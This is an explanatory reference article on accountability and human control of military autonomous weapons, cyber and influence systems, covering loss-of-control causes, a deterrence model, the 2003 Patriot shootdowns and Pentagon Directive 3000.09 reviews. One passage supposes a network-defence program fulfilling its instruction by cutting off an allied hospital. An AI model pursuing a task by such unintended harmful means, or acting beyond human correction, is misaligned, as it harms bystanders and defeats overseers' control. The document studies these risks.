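# Accountability and human control of military autonomous systems in kinetic, cyber and information operations

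## What it means to lose control of a military system, and how accountability could prevent it

Autonomous systems are machines and software that carry out a task without a person directing each step. Armed forces use them to strike targets, to attack and defend computer networks, and to influence what people believe. These systems sometimes do things that nobody who deployed them intended. Someone may then have to answer for the harm, and that prospect may lead a force to keep people in charge beforehand. Most of the public debate concerns *kinetic operations*, the use of physical force. The problem is harder in *cyber operations* (action against computer systems) and *information operations* (attempts to influence what people believe or do), because outsiders have more trouble noticing and tracing the harm.

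Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2026 they gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Governments have not yet agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

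### Three arrangements of people and weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Selecting a target means identifying the particular object or group that the weapon will engage. A drone that circles an area until its software recognises a ship, and then dives, is therefore autonomous, while a missile that steers itself to a ship an officer has picked out is not. The definition's wording may change, because the White House ordered an updated directive in June 2026, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2026).

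*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, describes the same difference in terms of what the user knows. Something in the surroundings triggers an autonomous weapon, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

The three roles a person can have in such a system are usually described in terms of a decision "loop". With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each attack. With a human *on the loop*, the system can find and fire on targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it, though *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) points out that the supervisor may have only a short time to veto an attack. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody takes part after launch. The Pentagon's categories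 (semi-autonomous, operator-supervised, autonomous) roughly match these, but the Pentagon counts supervised weapons as autonomous, whereas Bode uses that label only for weapons without human involvement or oversight.

The level of human control over a military system is largely a choice by its *deployer*, the armed force that decides to field and use it, including the commanders and officials who make those decisions. The Altius drone of the US firm Anduril can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, and the firm has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The same article describes the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence says can find and attack targets with no operator,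 and the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted radar emitters since the early 1990s and arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon long before it was written. In its targeting principles of April 2026, the Pentagon already anticipates a move from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them under human monitoring, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, although a Pentagon official said in the same report that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

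Sometimes it is unclear whether a human chose the target. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. The formation scatters before the swarm arrives, which raises the question of whether the swarm may now hunt the tanks one by one. A human chose the formation, but it is much less clear whether that choice still covers a single vehicle that the software finds in a treeline and classifies as one of those tanks.

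The three arrangements also apply fairly well to software. A person can approve every step of a network intrusion or every post in an influence campaign, can watch and interrupt, or can let the program run on its own. However, the Pentagon's directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities. Even with physical weapons, the important decisions may happen in software far from the munition, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the targeting software that fuses sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right.

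*Human control* means people's ability to foresee, limit, supervise and stop what a system does, so it covers more than keeping a person in the loop. Boulanin and colleagues sort the means of control into limits on the weapon (its target types, running time and area), limits on the environment (using it only where there are no civilians), and supervision by an operator who can intervene. An unsupervised weapon that runs for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea may be under better control than a supervised weapon over a city if its operator has only three seconds to object. That operator may have only *nominal control*, which is formal approval without the time, information or freedom to judge.

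### How a force loses control

A force loses control of a system when the system acts outside what its commanders intended and they cannot correct it in time. If a gun wrongly locks onto a friendly aircraft but the operator shuts it off before it fires, the force has kept control. A commander who orders an unlawful attack that the weapon carries out as instructed may have committed a crime without losing control of the weapon.

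The simplest cause of losing control is a malfunction, such as a failed sensor or a coding error. Operators can also lose control when every component works but the surroundings differ from those the testers anticipated, for example when a recognition system trained to identify tanks in the desert is used around farm machinery in snow. Testing before deployment gives limited protection against this. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, warns that an AI system that showed no unpredictable behaviour during validation can gradually develop it in use.

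Enemies look for the conditions under which a system fails, so its failure rate in friendly trials may be a poor guide to the rate in war. The Department of Defense lists enemy jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals), decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure. An enemy may even try to cause an accident for its political effect. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how it was guarding against foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm.

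When a communications link breaks, the system may still work perfectly, but its supervisor can no longer see or stop it, so the human is no longer on the loop but out of it. Whether the system then returns, waits or carries on depends on how it was designed. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final targets, but the drones could still adjust their flight after losing radio contact, according to Just Security. The continued flight was planned in that case, but the same feature is a hazard if the target has changed since contact was lost.

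Finally, a system can carry out its task by means that nobody intended. For example, a network-defence program instructed to keep a military service running might cut off an allied hospital because the hospital's traffic slows the service down. This could happen without a malfunction or enemy interference, because the instruction left out something its author took for granted. The Pentagon's list of causes does not name this form of losing control, though the list is open-ended and the department's ethical principles call for the ability to switch off systems that show unintended behaviour.

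These causes overlap (jamming is an attack that breaks a link), but responsibility for each falls on different people. The manufacturer and the testers answer for a malfunction, the commander for choosing an unfamiliar setting, and whoever framed the task for framing it badly. After enemy interference, all of them can blame the enemy. A human check is also more useful against some causes than others. A person who approves each target may catch a tractor that the software mistook for a tank, but cannot veto anything once the link is dead. A loss of control could also affect more targets than an ordinary weapon accident. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) note in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that one failure in an autonomous weapon could lead it to engage a large number of wrong targets.

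### From harm to penalty

*Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Government experts at the UN talks agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot be transferred to machines, as Boulanin and colleagues record. That principle does not guarantee that any person will be held accountable, and lawyers dispute whether existing law leaves a gap.

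Holland Michel objects to treating accountability as a yes-or-no matter, since a force can punish the wrong person, or give a soldier only a verbal reprimand for a decision that killed several civilians. He also distinguishes accountability from safety, two things people often confuse. A force can be very good at avoiding unintended harm and still hold nobody to account in the rare cases when it happens.

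For accountability to *prevent* a loss of control, it has to work in advance. The person deciding how much human control to keep must expect a failure to cost them something, and that expectation depends on a chain of five links:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone traces it to a particular force.
3. Someone traces it to a failure of control, as opposed to bad luck, bad intelligence or a deliberate choice.
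4. A body with the power to punish passes judgment.
5. The penalty reaches the person who chose the level of control.

Militaries are not guaranteed to monitor their own AI systems, and a force that doesn't has to rely on journalists, victims or the enemy to learn what its systems did. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

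*Attribution* means tracing an operation to the state or unit behind it, which is different from tracing the harm to a failure of control. For example, a 2021 UN report linked a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya to the Libyan government's forces, but outsiders still could not agree whether a person or a program had chosen its targets. Some analysts concluded that the drone had picked them itself, which its manufacturer, STM, disputes.

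Judgment is difficult when a technical error has no culprit. Holland Michel argues that it would be unreasonable to hold an operator responsible for a software error they had no way to detect, and that engineers who acted in good faith cannot be blamed for a defect nobody knew about. Adding people to the process does not necessarily help, since it can make it harder to work out whose decision mattered.

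Even a severe penalty may fall on the wrong person. After the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, some of the blame went to people for failing to respond properly to technical failures they had no reason to anticipate. The military equivalent would be to court-martial the operator while the official who cut the review time to three seconds keeps their post. That would make operators nervous but give the official no reason to restore the review time.

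The probabilities that each link will hold multiply, so moderate weakness in each makes the whole chain very weak. If every link held four times in five, a failure would lead to a penalty for the right person only about one time in three. Weak links also reduce the effort people put into the others. Investigators have little reason to reconstruct a machine's decisions if no tribunal will hear the case, and a tribunal has no logs to use if nobody kept them.

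### A rule for keeping the human check

A simple calculation shows how much the chain matters. It is this reference's own illustration, modelled on Gary Becker's account of offenders who weigh their gain against the penalty and the chance of suffering it. A force is deciding whether a human must approve each action. The chance of a failure is q0 without this check and q1 with it. K is the force's own loss from a failure (dead soldiers, wasted equipment, a spoiled mission), which it suffers even if nobody else finds out. L is the penalty. The chance that a failure is noticed is d, the chance that a noticed failure is attributed is a, and the chance that an attributed failure is sanctioned is s, which covers both the finding that control failed and the decision to punish. B is the military benefit the force gives up by keeping the check, mostly speed and the ability to operate without a radio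 link.

Without the check, the force expects to lose q0(K + d·a·s·L). With it, the force expects to lose q1(K + d·a·s·L) and also forgoes B. It should therefore keep the check when

(q0 − q1)(K + d·a·s·L) > B.

The numbers below are invented and in arbitrary units. In all three cases, q0 = 0.02, q1 = 0.005, L = 100 and B = 0.5.

| Operation | K | d | a | s | Expected penalty after a failure (d·a·s·L) | Left side of the rule | Keep the check? |
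|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic | 20 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25.65 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Cyber | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.34 | No |
| Information | 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.08 | No |

In the kinetic case, the force's own loss is not enough to make it keep the check, because with no penalty the left side is only 0.30. The prospect of a sanction makes the force keep it, but would no longer do so if the chance of sanction, s, fell from 0.3 to 0.15. In the cyber case, the force would keep the check if s rose from 0.1 to about 0.56, or if the penalty grew more than fivefold. In information operations, tougher courts would not be enough by themselves. Even if every operation that was noticed and attributed led to a sanction, the left side would rise only to 0.21, so notice and attribution would have to improve first.

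The result also depends on how well human approval works. If approval only halved the failure rate, from 0.02 to 0.01, the kinetic figure would drop to 0.46 and the force would do better without human approval. If approval made no difference to failures, the left side would be zero however large the penalty, so heavy sanctions could not justify the check on these terms. They may well still lead a force to keep it for show.

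The rule leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions could reverse its answer. It treats the force as a single person, but soldiers may suffer K, a ministry may bear L, and a commander may get the credit for B. It also assumes that the chance of sanction, s, is the same whether or not a human approves the attack. If Holland Michel is right that errors inside automated systems tend to be treated as blameless accidents, removing the human also lowers s. Suppose that in the kinetic case s is 0.3 with the check but only 0.1 without it. The advantage of keeping the check then falls from 0.68 to 0.34, and the force drops the check, partly because sanction is less likely without it.

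A force can also respond to the threat of punishment by hiding failures, which lowers d and leaves q0 unchanged. Averages understate the rare accident in which a system attacks many wrong targets at once, and nobody has a reliable failure rate for a new weapon facing an enemy who is trying to make it fail. B grows when a rival gains speed by dropping its own checks, and when a ship is under missile attack, the crew may die if human approval is slow. Accountability has purposes other than deterrence. Victims may be owed an explanation, and a force may learn something from an inquiry, even when the expected penalty is too small to change any commander's mind.

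## Why commanders want control, and what leads them to give it up

A force should keep the human check even when it expects no penalty, if its own losses from a failure (K in the rule for keeping the check) are large enough. Those losses can include a fight that nobody ordered. The American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre are among those who conclude that commanders have military reasons to keep people in charge.

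### The operational case for control

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures a weapon's danger by its *damage potential*, the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. Damage potential rises with the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, range and speed, and with the delay before anyone can intervene. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar signals, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If the same software fault made both mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would be more likely to find a friendly radar. It could still hit only one, because it destroys itself in the attack, whereas a reusable drone could keep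 attacking until it ran out of missiles.

Copies of the same software are likely to share the same flaw, while thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. A weapon that fails less often than a person can therefore still be the worse choice. Suppose soldiers hit one wrong target in every 100 attacks, while an autonomous weapon goes wrong in one attack in 1,000 but hits 20 wrong targets each time before anyone stops it. On average, the weapon hits two wrong targets per 100 attacks, twice as many as the soldiers.

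An autonomous weapon can also do harm by hitting a legitimate target at the wrong time. Scharre warns that a government sending an armed autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis may be delegating the decision to start hostilities. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* compares this risk to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading, and the article proposes a human "circuit breaker" for weapons.

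People who disagree about banning autonomous weapons can agree that militaries have practical reasons to keep humans in control. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, which argues for a ban, accepts that the risk of rapid friendly fire gives militaries a reason to keep a human as a fail-safe. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists unreliability in unfamiliar surroundings and weaker human oversight among the threats to military effectiveness. In contrast, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* rates the risk of friendly fire and civilian casualties from the commonly feared scenarios as low, partly because armed forces use weapons within a larger process. The Patriot shootdowns are a useful test of that argument because several parts of the larger process failed together.

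### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more crowded and ambiguous airspace, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. This guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too quickly for a person to direct each interception.

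On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that a descending jet could meet the criteria for this class because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not only those Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted "friend or foe" challenge, most likely because its transponder had lost power without alerting the airmen. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air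 picture.

Patriot shows its computers' conclusions to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The crew in Kuwait therefore had to decide based on an icon and an unanswered challenge. The British board estimated that they had about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

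After this first shootdown, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false missile track. Hawley writes that the officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning to prepare them. But in automatic mode, the system fired once a launcher was ready. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

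The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the official summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because they agreed, and that the command centre then ordered the launch. But if Hawley is right, nobody on the ground intended to fire at that moment.

Investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). US Central Command also decided not to discipline anyone for the second shootdown, although Hawley records that an Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order. The board also criticised the Army, concluding that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.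 The Army acknowledged in a 2003 briefing that officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success despite two mistaken shootdowns of coalition aircraft. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of those missiles did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period, so about one flight in 20,000 ended in a mistaken shootdown. But because there were so few enemy missiles, friendly aircraft made up two of the eleven targets that US crews engaged. The board concluded that a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor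 match for these conditions, and it recommended more operator control.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. The British recommended checking every aircraft's transponder after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning for all transponder failures.

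The improvements were limited. Training became only slightly longer, and crews still moved on before they were fully proficient. Hawley found that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent" in a later test of software meant to fix the problems. The request to release the software mostly left out these human problems.

The timing of the Army's response is a problem for the operational case. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automation in air defence. The Army already had strong reason to protect friendly pilots in 1992, but it did not act on the warnings until after three airmen had died.

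### Can a careful organisation avoid such accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would probably not have expected better training to solve the problem. His *normal accident theory* holds that serious accidents are inevitable, given enough time, in systems that are both complex and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before people can intervene. Scharre illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaky seal set off a chain of minor faults within 13 seconds, and because an indicator light had also failed, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. The standby order of 2003 fits the theory well, because the safeguard that commanders added to a complicated system combined with the automatic mode to create a new way of firing by accident.

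Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* are more optimistic. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe point to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks, where people do complex and dangerous work with few serious failures. People in these organisations stay wary even when things go well, and pay attention to small errors before they grow. Hawley thinks Patriot units fell short of this standard in 2003 and still did in 2017.

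The shootdowns don't settle the dispute, because the Army never really tried the optimists' remedy. After 1991, it reduced Patriot crews' experience and training. Even a determined effort might achieve less in air defence than on a carrier. Carrier crews launch and recover aircraft constantly and quickly learn from mistakes, whereas a Patriot crew may wait months for a real target. General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An air defence crew also faces an enemy who is trying to confuse it. Limiting the damage from any one failure of an autonomous weapon, for example by restricting its ammunition and flight time, therefore seems wise, since it helps whichever theory is right.

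### Limiting what one cannot watch

Economists and political scientists study the same problem among people. A superior delegates a task to a subordinate who knows more about the situation but may want something slightly different. If the superior cannot watch the subordinate, the usual answer is to limit the subordinate's choices.

Suppose an admiral has to decide how far a patrol boat may chase intruders. The right distance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 km, and only the boat's captain knows it. The captain is overeager and, if free to choose, always goes 20 km too far. The admiral measures the harm from each error by its square, because large errors do disproportionate harm. The average harm is 833 under a fixed order to go 50 km, 400 if the captain has complete freedom, and 293 if the captain is free up to 80 km, which is the best limit. If the captain goes 40 km too far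 instead, the average harm under complete freedom rises to 1,600, which is worse than under the fixed order, and the best limit falls to 60 km.

The same reasoning applies to an autonomous boat, but the admiral has fewer ways to influence it. Fear of a court martial may restrain a human captain, but it has no effect on software, so the admiral has to rely on testing, supervision and limits. The admiral may also know a captain's weaknesses from years of service. Software may make small errors on most days and then an enormous one, which makes a firm limit more valuable.

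In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler insists that a commander who delegates a task keeps the responsibility for it. His example is a US Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep at the time. The rule gives captains a strong reason to train crews they can trust without supervision. It works less well for software that a contractor wrote and someone else tested, because the captain may only be able to choose whether to switch it on.

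Nuclear forces face the most extreme version of the problem. Their weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders it and never work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the *always/never dilemma*. A lock that needs a code from the capital prevents a rogue officer from launching, but it may also prevent retaliation if the enemy destroys the capital first. Giving commanders in the field the codes would allow them to retaliate, but also to launch without authority.

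Fear of failing the "always" requirement, that weapons work whenever they are needed, can push a government towards automation. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz expects leaders who doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike to be more likely to use autonomous systems in those forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says militaries are often conservative about new capabilities but warns that overconfidence in automation could raise the risk of nuclear accidents. The "never" requirement, that weapons never fire when they shouldn't, is weaker for conventional weapons because a force can survive a few wrong shots, and commanders may accept them in exchange for a weapon that works when they need it.

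### Rulers who fear their own forces

Some governments want tight control for political reasons that have little to do with accidents. Rulers who fear a coup often promote officers for loyalty, set up rival units and require approval from the capital for ordinary troop movements, even though this makes their forces worse at fighting. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party rather than to the state, and political commissars serve alongside their commanders. A weapon that chooses targets without party supervision conflicts with this arrangement. If one started a clash near Taiwan, the leadership could lose control over whether China goes to war.

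But machines also appeal to such a government. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. A drone would not refuse on moral grounds, and it has no political loyalties. However, someone who stole the access codes might turn a whole fleet against the ruler, whereas a plotting general has to win over many officers and soldiers. Defense One also warns that foreign hackers could redirect an autonomous vehicle just by changing its high-level instructions.

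A fearful ruler may therefore prefer weapons that need few soldiers to operate them but cannot fire without permission from the capital. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far this influences what China buys. That kind of control protects the ruler, and it would not help protesters or foreign civilians if the ruler ordered an attack on them.

### Why forces give control up

In Ukraine, jamming is the most immediate reason to give software more to do. According to CSIS, drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and most become useless if jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the pilot. The link is especially fragile in the last stretch of flight, when the drone descends and approaches the jammers around its target. One solution is for the operator to pick a target on the video feed and let software steer the drone the rest of the way. CSIS describes target recognition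 and navigation aids as already routine in Ukraine.

This delegation is narrow because a person has chosen the target and the software is in control only briefly, so the potential damage is closer to the HARM's than to the Harpy's. Jamming is also a reason to let drones search for targets themselves, since they may otherwise be unable to strike at all, but doing so requires much more confidence in the software.

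Forces are also short of operators. CSIS counts three to six people for a strike by one small drone, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensor feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so it has much to gain from automation. Software that flies the drone and monitors its sensors would free most of the crew and still leave the decision to attack with the commander.

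The need for speed is a better argument for giving up case-by-case approval. At least 30 countries had deployed defensive systems with a human-supervised autonomous mode when Defense One's article appeared. Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling each shot. Large numbers of drones create a similar problem. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, or about 170 a day. These drones are fairly slow, so a person could probably assess one in time, but may not manage dozens at once.

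The last pressure is fear of a rival. NDU Press (2017) warned that potential adversaries might field fully autonomous weapons while the United States limited its own. According to Filler, competition with China has led people to see speed as necessary for survival, which encourages forces to field systems before they understand the systems' limits. The Pentagon's 2026 orders to speed up AI adoption add to the pressure. CSIS argues that caution carries risks because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and learning from every engagement. Yet CSIS also states that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia is only the closest, so Russia's lead may be smaller than CSIS's argument implies. CSIS also proposes a fairly modest remedy, which is for US forces to experiment in exercises, where they could gain experience without giving up control in combat.

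Moving faster than an opponent isn't always an advantage. According to NTI, Horowitz points out that fighting at machine speed could help a country win sooner but could also make it lose sooner. But Filler argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system in favour of a slower or less discriminating human process is accepting avoidable harm. Filler's argument is a good reason to use such a system where testing has shown that it is more precise, but a commander can't infer that precision from a rival's haste.

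### Whose losses count

The Patriot case shows that self-interest can restore control without punishment. The Air Force stopped the automatic firing even though nobody was disciplined. The victims were on its own side, and nobody could overlook a missing aircraft. The Air Force also had pilots at risk and the authority to restrict the batteries. Self-interest is much weaker when the people who choose the level of control don't bear the losses, or when they can blame a failure on enemy action.

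The choice of remedy also matters. Giving operators more time to check a target makes everyone in the air safer, while a better encrypted transponder protects only the aircraft that carry one, and airliners do not. A force that cares only about its own losses has no reason to prefer longer checks if transponders are cheaper. It can also protect its troops without making a weapon more reliable, by using the weapon only where it has no troops. A drone that hunts for vehicles deep in enemy territory may threaten many civilians but none of the soldiers who launched it.

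Autonomy can therefore weaken the self-interest that is supposed to limit it, because it lets a force keep its soldiers further from the fighting. NDU Press suggests that this lower risk to soldiers might also make states more willing to use force. In the earlier kinetic example, the force's own loss from a failure was 20, and it kept the human check. If that loss fell to 1, the left side of the rule would drop from 0.68 to 0.40, below the 0.5 needed, and the force would remove the check. The penalty would have to rise by about a quarter for the force to keep the check.

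## Reviews and rules inside the military before a system is used

A military can order its officials to consider losses that its commanders might otherwise ignore. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires reviewers to check the risks to anyone who is not a target, so they must ask the same questions about a drone that threatens only foreign civilians as about one that threatens American pilots. Because the review comes before the weapon is in use, it does not depend on anyone noticing or tracing harm, but it does require officials who are willing to refuse a weapon their department wants.

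### One drone's route through the directive

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that circles over an area for an hour, looks for truck-mounted rocket launchers and dives on any it recognises. The Army first has to check whether the Department of Defense's directive applies. The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyberspace capabilities, but it covers this drone because the drone is armed and guided.

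The Army's drone is autonomous because its target, "any launcher of this model," is a type, and under the directive a type does not count as a specific group. If an operator picked each launcher, or a specific group such as one formation, the drone would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior review. The same distinction makes the scattered tank formation that Just Security describes a difficult case, and how it is resolved could determine whether senior officials review such a weapon at all.

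Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review:

- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting only equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably fall under the first exemption, since it defends bases against missiles while an operator watches. The exemption makes sense when a missile may arrive within seconds. But the exemption depends on what the designers intend the weapon to hit, and in 2003 Patriot's software misclassified a crewed jet as a missile.

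The service that wants the weapon initially decides whether the weapon is exempt. It has to document its reasons. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice, but the directive does not require it to.

The Army's drone fits none of the exemptions, so it needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
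|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Testers have assessed the drone under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
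| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes that could cause failures |

The first review comes fairly late, because in most smaller programmes formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, when the Army may already have spent a lot of money on the drone. The Army could not easily avoid the second review by calling the drone a prototype, because "fielding" covers any weapon that a force makes available for operational use.

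The directive requires "rigorous" testing but sets no pass mark. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that the drone will work against an enemy who adapts, and for a risk of unintended attacks that is "acceptable" given the mission. To be 95% confident that the drone attacks the wrong thing on fewer than one flight in 200, reviewers would need about 600 test flights without an error, because a drone with exactly that failure rate would have a 5% chance of passing such a test. After 200 flights without an error, they could only rule out failure rates above about 1.5%. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble combat, but the enemy will try to create conditions that the tests didn't cover. Simulations can provide many more trials, but only of situations that someone thought to simulate.

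Even after approval, the drone needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. But the directive also calls for engineers to be able to reprogram it quickly. If new decoys appeared every few weeks during a war, the Army would have to either keep asking busy senior Pentagon officials for new reviews or decide that each change was too small to need one.

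The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The separate requirements for testing and a legal review would still apply, but no senior official would have to verify that the testing was good enough before the drone reached the troops.

The directive sets no penalties of its own. It also does not require the Pentagon to publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often reviewers reject a weapon or send it back for changes.

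### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The directive's requirement for human judgment cannot mean that a person has to approve every target, because the directive also provides a way to approve weapons that select targets themselves. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where a drone flies, for how long and what it can attack. Sending it over a stretch of desert after scouts have confirmed that no civilian lorries are nearby might well meet the requirement.

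The phrase does not require a supervisor who can stop each attack either, and the directive does not prohibit unsupervised weapons. The directive does require clear procedures for switching functions off, but these are of little use once the radio link has failed. It also requires the weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, to stop the attack or ask for more input. A drone that has lost its link could still meet this requirement by ending its search when a timer runs out.

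This flexibility has advantages. A crew under missile attack needs a different kind of control from a unit hunting vehicles near a town, and a rule that a person must approve every shot could lead to many hurried approvals. But the rule is vague. If an engineer, a commander and an under secretary each have a different idea of what is appropriate, an investigator may struggle to prove that any of them broke it. According to NDTV, campaigners want a stronger safeguard, "meaningful human control". But "meaningful" would need a definition too.

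### How a weapons review differs

A *weapons review* examines whether a force can lawfully use a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires the treaty's parties to conduct these reviews. The United States never ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 requires them for all the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it covers, including those exempt from senior review.

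The lawyers have a narrower task than the senior officials. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. They may find that the Army's drone would be lawful over empty desert but unlawful in a town, and approve it on the condition that it isn't used in towns. The senior officials can still reject a lawful drone because it endangers friendly troops or an enemy could hack it too easily.

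Autonomy makes the lawyers' job harder. When they review a rifle, they can leave the choice of target to the soldier, but the drone's software makes part of that choice. The lawyers therefore need to know how often the software confuses a rocket launcher with a fire engine, and in what conditions. They depend on much the same test data as the senior officials, so poor testing can undermine both reviews.

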